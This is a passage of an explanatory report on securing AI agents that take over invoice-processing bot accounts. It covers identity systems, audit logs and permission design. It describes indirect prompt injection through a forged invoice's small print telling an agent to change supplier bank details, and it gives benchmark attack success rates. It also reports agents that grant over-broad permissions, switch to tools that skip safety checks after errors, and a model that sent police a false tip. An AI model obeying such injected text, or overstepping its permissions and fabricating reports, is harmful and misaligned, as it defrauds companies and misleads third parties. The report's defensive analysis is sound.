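- Entra's risk detection learns from human sign-ins. Agent traffic through user accounts makes it less accurate for both agents and people.
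- Access reviews follow people as they join, change jobs and leave. They may wrongly remove an agent's access.

### What a well-run bot account already provides

All three objections to user accounts also apply to the invoice bot. They are good reasons not to treat software as a person, but they don't show that an AI agent needs a different kind of account from a bot's.

A company that follows good RPA practice already has a named sponsor and custodian for each bot account. The account has only the permissions its work requires, a vault changes its password, and the log records its actions under a name that no person uses. The company can keep these controls when an AI agent replaces the bot, although it has to work out the agent's permissions without a script.

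The accounts payable system also enforces its own roles, so an agent whose role includes editing bank details can edit them whatever type of account it has in Entra. The best argument against expecting much from a new account type is that the invoice agent's most dangerous permission is in an application that Entra may not control.

Agent identities are not an entirely new type of account, since Microsoft built them as service principals with an "agent" subtype. Microsoft also lets ordinary service principals request access packages, so expiring access isn't exclusive to agent identities.

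A hypothetical case helps separate the effects of the account from those of its permissions. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that gives an unattended purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system has approved the changes automatically.

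Bradshaw blames both "the wrong identity and the wrong authority model". The authority model explains more of the damage, because an agent identity with the same permissions could have made the same changes, and the finance system would still have approved them. A separate identity with a named sponsor would mainly have helped the investigation.

The case for bot accounts depends on companies managing them well. GSA had written rules for its bots but didn't complete the annual reviews or promptly remove access. Entra's blueprints and sponsor notices would make some of that work easier. A company with ten carefully managed bot accounts would probably gain little from these features, while one whose employees create hundreds of agents would gain a good deal.

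### NIST's position

Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST support part of each argument in their August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*. They want each agent to have its own identity, but argue that many problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades and that existing standards are the right foundation for solving them.

One such problem is the long-lived API key, a code that lets a program use an online service. A developer can get an agent working quickly by giving it a key, but the key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or log can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many agents exist only briefly, and that their credentials and permissions should be equally short-lived.

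They recommend building on standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a service accept a limited token instead of a user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities they can prove cryptographically. They also warn that a company can adopt modern protocols and still grant overly broad permissions. Entra's tokens fit this advice, but so do other designs. A dedicated bot account would satisfy their call for a separate identity, though its password would last longer than a typical token unless the vault changed it often.

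One reader commented below the post that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The same is true of a human clerk, and companies have long dealt with it by adding checks on the transaction itself, such as requiring a second person to approve a change of bank details.

Flanagan, a writer on digital identity, also saw old problems returning at recent meetings on internet standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) expects AI to make these problems faster and larger. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

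NIST is still developing its approach to agent identity. In October, Booth (2026) and three NIST colleagues continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". It describes the project as potential and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has released a summary of the comments on its February concept paper and now takes feedback continuously. According to the conference summary of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST is also planning a demonstration project.

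### Signing in to an application through its screen

An agent identity works with services that accept Entra's tokens. But computer-use agents often use applications that show a login page, and many older applications accept only a username and password.

| What the application requires | Can an agent identity sign in on screen? | What the company can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Its own username and password | No, because it has no password | A bot account with a stored password |
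| Single sign-on through Entra's login page | No | The application's API, if it has one |
| An Entra user account, as some Microsoft services do | Not by itself | The paired user account, through a supported connection |

The invoice agent's accounts payable system is in the first row, so the company has to create an application account, store its password and let the agent's software enter it, as Copilot Studio does. This application account is a bot account, so all the earlier advice about narrow roles and vaults still applies.

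The second row is more surprising, because the application already trusts Entra. Microsoft says that agent identities can't sign in to Entra's login pages, so they can't use single sign-on through OpenID Connect or SAML, the standards many business websites rely on. It advises companies to connect agents through web APIs, which let programs exchange data without using a screen. This is sensible where a suitable API exists, but companies often use RPA or a computer-use agent because there isn't one.

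The paired user account probably doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft writes that AI agents don't use passwords, text-message codes, passkeys or authenticator apps, which suggests that an agent using a paired account would have nothing to enter on an ordinary login page.

An agent identity could still protect the bot account's password. Microsoft lets administrators assign Azure roles to agent identities, so a company building its own system could allow an agent identity to retrieve the password from Azure Key Vault. Disabling that identity would then block the next retrieval, but it wouldn't end an open session or stop anyone who had a copy of the password from using it.

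Retiring the agent also takes more than deleting its identity. According to Microsoft, the paired user account stays in the directory until an administrator removes it. It can no longer sign in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted. The agent's account in the accounts payable application is a greater risk because it may still work. Entra doesn't manage that application's list of users, so somebody has to close the account there.

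### Whose name appears in the log

Suppose a supplier complains in April that it hasn't been paid, and the accounts payable log shows that someone changed the supplier's bank account number on 1 March. If a human clerk made the change, an investigator would ask the clerk why and look for a phone call or email from a fraudster. If an AI agent made it, the investigator would search the invoice the agent had read for a hidden instruction and check other suppliers whose invoices the agent had processed. Staff would also need to stop the agent before its next run.

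When the agent uses a clerk's login, the log gives the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent acted. An innocent clerk might be accused of fraud, and a dishonest one could blame the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo are concerned about non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that whoever did it can't credibly deny it. They consider it particularly important for financial transactions.

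Entra makes this distinction in some logs but not others:

| Log | What it records | How an agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in logs | Sign-ins and tokens | As an agent identity or an agent's user account |
| Entra audit logs | Changes to the directory | As a service principal or a user |
| Microsoft Graph activity logs | Requests to Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud data | As an application or a user |
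| Accounts payable log | Invoices and supplier changes | Under the application account's username |

Microsoft says its Graph activity logs "don't currently separate agent identities from other identity types". An agent's request carries an identifier, but an investigator has to match the log entry with Entra's sign-in logs to find out whether the identifier belongs to an agent. The audit logs also need a further lookup.

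This gap is odd because the first reason Microsoft gives for agent identities is the need to distinguish agents' operations from those of people and other software. The extra lookup is manageable in an investigation but more awkward for a live alert, which would have to match the two logs before notifying staff that an agent had acted. It also means that a company should keep its sign-in logs for at least as long as its Graph logs.

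A simpler way to label a bot's account is to put "DW" in its username, as GSA's playbook does. The company can use this method in the accounts payable system, where Entra's labels don't appear.

Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity. But according to Microsoft, agents in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for developers, share one identity per project until the developer publishes them, when each gets its own. If developers test agents on real supplier data before publishing them, the log entries could fail to show which agent acted.

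Knowing which agent made a change may not explain why it did so. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance for organisations that use AI agents, describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. In the supplier's case, if the agent had a separate account, the investigator would know that the invoice agent changed the number. To learn why, the investigator would need the invoice and the screenshots from that run, if the company still had them.

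## Text on the screen that redirects a signed-in agent

Suppose a forged invoice arrives in the company's invoice folder. The forger has added a line of small print below the total, instructing whoever processes the invoice to replace the bank details on file with the ones shown.

The invoice bot would not act on this line, because its script reads only the four values it needs. If a developer had also made the script copy remarks into a notes field, the bot would type the line there and open the next file. The script handles the line as data, so the line cannot add a step to the script. But the bot would have copied the attack into the accounts payable system, where it could do harm later if an AI agent read the notes field.

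A computer-use agent receives the line together with the company's instructions, and its model chooses the next action based on both. If the model treats the line as part of the task, the agent opens the supplier's record, enters the new account number and saves it, all of which the clerk role permits.

Text that redirects an agent in this way is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In a direct injection, a user types something meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. A forger can therefore attempt an indirect injection without an account at the company, as long as they have an address to send invoices to.

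Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database never runs it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence because they don't distinguish instructions from data. They only predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions it finds in data, but they may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

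### A valid login acting for an outsider

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The forger can't sign in to the accounts payable system, but the agent can, and its role includes editing bank details. The forger can exploit that permission by putting a sentence where the agent will read it.

When text on the screen redirects a signed-in agent, every check on the login still gives the correct result. The password came from the vault, the request came from the agent's usual machine, and the session belongs to the account the administrator created for it. The accounts payable system then confirms that this account may edit bank details. A hardware key or an Entra token would make no difference, since each proves only which account is acting. A stolen password might produce a login from an unfamiliar computer, but nothing about this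 login is unusual.

Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. Suppose a reporting program may write to any file on a server, and a user tells it to save a report over the payroll file. The programmer can add a check that the user may write to that file. The check works because the program has a reliable record of who made the request. An AI agent has no equally reliable way to tell whether the request to change the bank details came from the invoice or the company. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the risk and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

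David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent from working, because a supplier can't enter anything in the accounts payable system. Under a looser and more useful version, an agent reading a supplier's invoice could do only what the company would let that supplier do through an online form. The agent could submit an invoice for approval, but it couldn't change a bank account number without a further check.

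### A competition to mislead agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which people wrote attacks against leading AI models. The researchers designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight tested computer-use agents, and the rest tested agents that write code or call other software directly.

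For the computer-use scenarios, the researchers built simple websites, including booking systems, content moderation dashboards and approval workflows. Each scenario has a harmless user task, a place where the attacker can insert text, a harmful action the attacker wants, and criteria for success. The text goes in a sidebar, an advertisement or another spot an outsider might control. The approval workflows are the closest to the invoice desk, since a misled agent might approve something it shouldn't.

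An earlier test environment, *RedTeamCUA* (2025), combined websites with a desktop operating system, so an attack could begin in one and do its damage in the other. It measured success by running a check on whether the agent had completed the harmful task, which is stricter than relying on the agent's own account.

The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions, choosing 1,804 that worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for 37 scenarios. The attacks try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. The main measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

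| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%.

These figures combine all three types of agent. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for calling tools. A company whose agent works through the screen should base its plans on the 4.1% rate.

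The invoice desk may also be harder to protect than the competition's websites. An agent can ignore an advertisement and still do its job, but it has to read the invoice, where bank details normally appear. Forged notices that a supplier has changed banks also fool human clerks, and they may contain nothing that resembles a command to a machine.

Benchmark results also go out of date as attackers learn. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, and the September figure is 4.8%. The nine scenarios and 670 attacks that Anthropic added to its report between the two probably explain most of the rise.

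### An attacker that adapts

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks according to how models respond. In the computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per model. The results below are for models that reason before acting, without extra safeguards:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
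|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 2,800) | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (5 of 2,800) | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |

In February 2026, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat.

Anthropic considers the test generous to the attacker because Shade practises on the same scenarios it is later tested on. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each failure. That argument is fair for a forger who knows nothing about the company, but weaker for one who buys the same accounts payable software, rents the same model and practises in private.

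The success rate can also depend heavily on the attacker. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks, its success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts. Anthropic gives no such result for computer use. The 0.07% therefore measures Fable 5.1 against one attacker on 14 sets of screens, and a company can't assume it would hold against every attacker.

The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 22 September 2026) reports that this newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, which matters if the person giving the agent its task is dishonest. For repetitive work such as invoices, a company might choose a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec,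 2026) reports that this model has also become better at resisting prompt injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own test results for three GPT-5.6 models in August. Average success rates for indirect attacks ranged from 2.94% to 3.77% across the models. Direct attacks on one of them, Sol, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic used different environments and attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank their models against each other. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

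### From one attempt to a year of invoices

A rate of 0.07% looks negligible, but an attacker can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the company receives one malicious invoice every working day, or 250 a year, and nobody reacts to the failed ones. With Fable 5.1's rate of 2 in 2,800, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is

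1 − (1 − 2/2,800)^250 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

With Fable 5's rate of 2.5%, the chance is 99.8%. For a company that receives only ten malicious invoices a year, the chance would be about 0.7% with Fable 5.1 and 22% with Fable 5.

The 16% is very uncertain because it rests on only two successes. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.26% per attempt, which gives a chance of between 2% and 48% over 250 attempts. The Gray Swan benchmark suggests an even higher chance of 50% over the year, based on a 4.1% chance over 15 attempts, or about 0.28% per attempt.

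Attempts also aren't really independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports a measured success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. Some screens apparently withstood every attempt while others failed often. An average rate can therefore overstate the danger for one company and badly understate it for another.

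Whether agents fail independently hardly matters to an attacker. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows it. A forger who sends one invoice to each of 10,000 companies whose agents fail at Fable 5.1's rate can expect about seven successes, without needing to know in advance which companies will be fooled.

Developers add safeguards outside the model to lower the rate of successful attacks. Anthropic's prompt injection probes flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the computer-use test, the probes reduced Sonnet 5's rate from 2.25% to 1.46% but left Fable 5.1's at 0.07%. Anthropic's auto mode adds a classifier, a second model that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In a separate browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without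 safeguards and none in auto mode.

That is a strong result, though zero successes in 1,100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practised against auto mode itself might do better. At the invoice desk, the classifier would also have difficulty detecting fraud from the action alone, because a fraudulent change of bank details takes the same clicks as a genuine one.

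The safeguards can also change which model does the work. When one of Anthropic's filters for hazardous subjects, such as cyberattacks, blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model handles the request instead. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against these older models. An invoice would rarely trigger such a filter by accident, but a company can't be certain that the model it chose is the one reading the screen.

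### What a narrower account changes

All these measures affect how likely an attack is to mislead the agent, while the account's permissions affect how much damage follows. The OWASP list of the main risks for AI agents, as cited in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), likewise has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goal and for abusing its identity and privileges.

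David C puts the potential impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, this means looking through P, the set of actions its account permits, and finding the most harmful one:

H(P) = the greatest harm that any action in P can cause.

Removing an action from P can reduce H but can't increase it. For the scripted bot, H depends only on the permitted actions that are also in its script, P ∩ S.

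A rough estimate of the yearly loss is n × p × H, where n is the number of attacks, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and H is the average loss from each success. Suppose again that the company receives 250 malicious invoices a year, and that nobody tightens security after the first loss. If the agent can edit bank details, assume each success diverts a $60,000 payment. If it can't, the worst a misled agent can do is enter a false invoice. Assume such an invoice is for $5,000 and the staff who approve payments miss one in ten, so the average loss is $500.

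| Expected loss per year | Agent can edit bank details | Agent can't edit bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's rate (2.5%) | $375,000 | About $3,100 |
| Fable 5.1's rate (0.07%) | About $10,700 | About $90 |

The dollar amounts are invented, so the exact ratios mean little. But the table shows that a company with the weaker model and the narrow account can expect to lose less than one with the stronger model and the broad account. The narrow account doesn't make the agent harder to mislead, since in both columns the same share of forged invoices gets it to attempt something it shouldn't.

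Restricting the account's permissions also lasts better than lowering p. A stronger attacker can quickly raise p, as Gray Swan did in the coding test, but no wording in an invoice can give the account a permission it lacks, as long as the accounts payable system enforces its own rules.

Anthropic's tests can't confirm the size of this benefit, because they compare models and safeguards, not accounts. Every scenario lets the agent carry out the harmful action, since otherwise no attack could succeed. To measure the effect of permissions, researchers would have to run the same attacks against the same agent on a broad account and then on a narrow one, and compare the total damage. They would also need to let the attacker choose a new target for the narrow account, because a forger who learned that the agent couldn't edit bank details would try whatever it could still do.

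The forger can still misuse even the narrow account. The agent has to be able to enter invoices, so a hidden instruction might make it enter a higher amount than the invoice shows or record the same invoice twice. It also has to look up suppliers, and if their account numbers appear on the same screen, the forger could try to make the agent copy them somewhere an outsider can read them. An administrator who considers only the agent's rights to change data will miss this risk. Hiding account numbers from the agent's role would help, as would blocking websites where it might send them.

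Narrow permissions can also expose an attack. David C recommends watching for failed requests, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed. When a misled agent on the broad account changes a bank account number, the log shows a routine edit by an authorised user. On the narrow account, the accounts payable system refuses the edit, and an agent whose only job is entering invoices has no good reason to try it. One such refusal would justify stopping the agent and reading the invoice it had open. But if the application hides the edit button from users who lack the right to edit, the agent may find nothing to click, and the log will contain no refusal.

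## Agents that take more access than the task needs

An AI agent may also use access it doesn't need when no forger has put an instruction on the screen. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, tested this with ordinary tasks that required the agent to choose a permission, such as uploading a file or giving a ride service a pickup location. They sorted the choices into three levels:

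- Minimum: the narrowest access that is enough for the task, such as one chosen photo.
- Broad: more access than the task needs, such as a whole photo library.
- Deny: a refusal of access that the task requires. This grants the least, but it counts as a mistake because the agent can't then do the job.

### Permission screens with a suggested answer

The researchers kept the tasks, the options and each option's effect the same, and changed only how the screen presented them. On a neutral screen, all the options looked alike and none was selected. On other screens, one option was more prominent, selected in advance, or both. The researchers did this for each of the three levels, and varied the panel's style, position and size to produce ten layouts.

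Five of the tasks needed a single permission, which gave 50 screens for each way of presenting the options. The researchers tested two open-weight models, the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the newer but smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and a commercial model from OpenAI, GPT6-Luna. The table shows how often each agent finished its task without choosing the minimum. Denying the permission would have made the task fail, so in these cases the agent must have granted more access than the task needed.

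| Screen | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Broad option prominent | 56% | 78% | 36% |
| Broad option preselected | 54% | 88% | 54% |
| Broad option prominent and preselected | 72% | 88% | 60% |
| Minimum option preselected | 4% | 0% | 0% |

All three agents sometimes granted too much access even on the neutral screen. When the screen favoured the broad option in both ways, they still completed 98% to 100% of their tasks, so a company that checked only whether the work got done would have noticed nothing wrong.

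The percentages are rough because the 50 screens came from only five tasks. GPT6-Luna also did better on two further tasks that each needed two permissions, choosing correctly on 80% of the screens with both cues. But the basic finding is believable, since the same agents behaved very differently when only the presentation changed. It also doesn't depend on a malicious designer, because plenty of ordinary software highlights the button that grants the most access.

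Telling the agents to choose only the minimum permission helped, but they still often chose wrongly. With both cues present, this instruction raised GPT6-Luna's share of correct choices from 40% to 56%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 12% to 22%. A more detailed prompt told the agent to work out what access the task required and then check its choice. With that prompt, GPT6-Luna chose correctly 98% of the time, but Qwen3.5-9B only 26%.

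The researchers had more success with a second check by a model that received the options as text, without the screenshot, so it could not see which button stood out. With this check, all three agents chose correctly at least 96% of the time on these screens. The method depends on a capable model, as it failed on the tasks with two permissions when Qwen3.5-9B was both the agent and the checker.

A bot's developer normally chooses the permission once, and the script clicks the same option on every run, although a script that only presses "OK" would accept whatever the default was. An agent chooses again each time, but its account still limits the damage from a bad choice. If the invoice agent's Windows account can open only the invoice folder, clicking "allow all files" should not expose the payroll folder. An administrator can also set permissions in advance so that the agent never sees the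 permission prompt.

### Powerful tools and temporary errors

Many agents act by calling software tools directly instead of clicking on a screen, and they too may choose tools with more access than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six tools that can each complete it, three with modest permissions and three with excessive ones.

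In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The modest tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks, notifications and audit log. The powerful tools can write directly to the employee database, bypassing all of these, or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

The modest tools also produce temporary errors. The first time the agent calls one, it might get a message that the system is down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry, switch to another modest tool, use a powerful one or stop.

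Six of the 11 models tested used a powerful tool before trying all the less powerful ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

GPT-5.2 rarely began with a powerful tool, doing so in 5 scenarios. It used a powerful tool after trying one less powerful tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35. Its choices became worse as errors accumulated, though the errors had nothing to do with permissions.

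Most models were especially likely to use tools that gave them administrator-level authority or skipped a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B used the more powerful tools in 42% of scenarios where they gave administrator-level authority and 46% where they skipped a safety check, but in only 13% where they affected more people or systems than necessary. The skipped checks are the greater worry for an invoice desk, because fraud controls consist largely of checks.

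### Labelling the tools

An agent might choose a powerful tool because it isn't told how powerful the tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models to test whether labelling the tools would help. Each label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In the personnel example, the less powerful tools were labelled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4, and the powerful ones were labelled "administer" with a cost of 8 or 9.

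The researchers compared four main arrangements: no help, labels alone, an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, and both together. The table shows how often five of the models used a powerful tool at any point:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
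| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

These rates are much higher than those from the original measure, which does not count the use of a powerful tool once the agent has tried every modest one. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 took excessive power in only 18.0% of scenarios with no help. But each modest tool would have worked on a second call, so using a powerful one was still unnecessary. The finding that six of 11 models exceeded 30% therefore probably understates the problem.

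The choice of measure also affects how useful the labels look. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the original rate from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of scenarios with any use of a powerful tool fell by only about four points. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one modest tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the labels alone, it tried all three modest tools once before using the same powerful one. With both, it called the first modest tool again, and that worked.

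The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with tools' typical response times, no model made appreciably fewer excessive choices, and two made significantly more. With both the labels and the instruction, all five models in the table used powerful tools less often than with neither, but three still used them in more than a third of scenarios. The researchers conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but can't replace it.

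Claude Sonnet 4.6 used powerful tools at a low rate, but with no help it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually tried each modest tool once and then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, and at an invoice desk a clerk could take over, but a company would get little work from an agent that gave up at most temporary faults. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0% and reduced its use of powerful tools.

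These tests used simulated tools, and none of the models is the latest from its developer. The results also depend on the set-up. By the original measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, where it often called tools that didn't exist. I put more weight on the effect of errors than on any model's exact rate. When the researchers removed the errors for two small Qwen models, the share of scenarios in which the models used a powerful tool fell from 70.4% to 8.1% for one and from 87.7% to 6.1% for the other.

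The invoice agent could face a similar choice if the accounts payable system rejected an invoice because its bank account number differed from the one on file. A script with no step for this error would stop. An agent with the clerk role could clear the error by editing the supplier's record, just to finish its task and without any hidden instruction in the invoice.

After an administrator removes a permission, the agent may also respond to refusals by looking for another way to get the same result. The experiments used temporary errors, not refusals, so they don't show how often this would happen. Still, an administrator who removes the right to edit bank details should check whether the role allows the same change by another route, such as a bulk import screen.

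### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models took actions on outside systems that they should not have taken. In one case, in July 2026, an AI agent caused trouble on a real website without using any special permission.

Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything that could do damage, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

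One of the pages concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a message saying that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe the killer.

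The rest took almost three months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it, 72 days later |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, after another nine days |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The harm appears to have been small. After hearing from Anthropic, the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic describes the cases in its report as having "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic can take little credit for it, because the police website's spam marking stopped the tip. Officials have not explained why it was marked. If it had got through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

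The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The delay is a more serious failure than the single tip, because Anthropic might have taken just as long to find out if the model had sent false information to a hundred other sites that night. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip, so they could not easily have discovered the incident themselves.

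Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This resembles the switch to powerful tools after an error. The police tip fits the description less well, because no restriction blocked the model. A form was available, and the model's instructions didn't rule out using it.

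### Actions that need no account

The tip form almost certainly did not require an account. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or create one, and the company describes the incident as the submission of a sensitive form, without mentioning a login. The model apparently left the name and contact fields blank. Police also have reason not to require an account, since they want tips from people who may not wish to identify themselves.

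If so, no change to an account's permissions could have prevented the tip. Let P again be the actions that an agent's account permits, and let W be the actions open to anybody on the websites it can reach. Without a script to narrow the choice, the agent can take any action in

P ∪ W.

Least privilege reduces P but does not change W. An agent with no account, and therefore an empty P, could still have sent the tip. A credential vault or an Entra identity would have made no difference, because the police website accepted the form without identifying the sender.

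A company can only make W smaller by limiting which sites the agent can reach or what it can send to them. A firewall that blocked the police website would have stopped the tip, and so would Copilot Studio's allow list, since it blocks clicks and typing on unlisted pages.

Neither measure suits a test on randomly selected pages, because nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will visit. Anthropic could instead have used saved copies of the pages, or put a filter between the browser and the internet that allowed pages to load but blocked form submissions. Telling the model not to submit forms would have been easier still and might well have worked, but it would have depended on the model following the instruction.

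An invoice agent usually needs only a few sites, so a strict list of allowed sites is practical. Without one, the agent could try to settle a disputed invoice by writing to a supplier through the supplier's public web contact form. It might disclose what the company pays or promise a payment nobody had approved. The accounts payable system would not log the message, because the agent would not have used its account there.

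### Spare access that bots never used

Organisations routinely leave accounts with more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that expand and contract with the task. It cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excessive permissions. The paper argues that excess permissions persist because their holders never use most of them.

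Leaving bots with more access than they needed was an understandable compromise. If the invoice bot's role included the right to edit bank details, an administrator who removed that right would see no benefit and might break something, such as a rarely used step that nobody remembered. Keeping the right violated least privilege, but the bot's script never used it.

An AI agent may misuse an unneeded permission on an ordinary working day. If an agent entering 200 invoices a day did so once in every 1,000 invoices, it would make about one wrong change a week. The administrator therefore has a much stronger reason to remove the permission, even though doing so might interrupt some work.

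A clean history is also less reassuring, because an agent that had not edited any bank details for a year might not have encountered the error message that would lead it to the edit button.

Access to websites needs the same scrutiny. A company may have let its invoice bot's machine reach any website for years without trouble, because the script visited only one address. GSA required its project teams to request access to each website a bot needed, which may have seemed excessive for software that could not choose to visit other sites. A company that skipped this step for its bots should complete it before an AI agent starts using the machine.

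## An experiment in granting permissions task by task

Task scoping would give the invoice agent the right to edit bank details only for an invoice that needs it, and withdraw the right afterwards. But something has to determine which permissions each task needs before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could identify them from a description of the task.

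### Three checks on each permission

Noyan's system grants a permission only if three checks allow it:

- The department ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions that an agent working for that department may ever hold.
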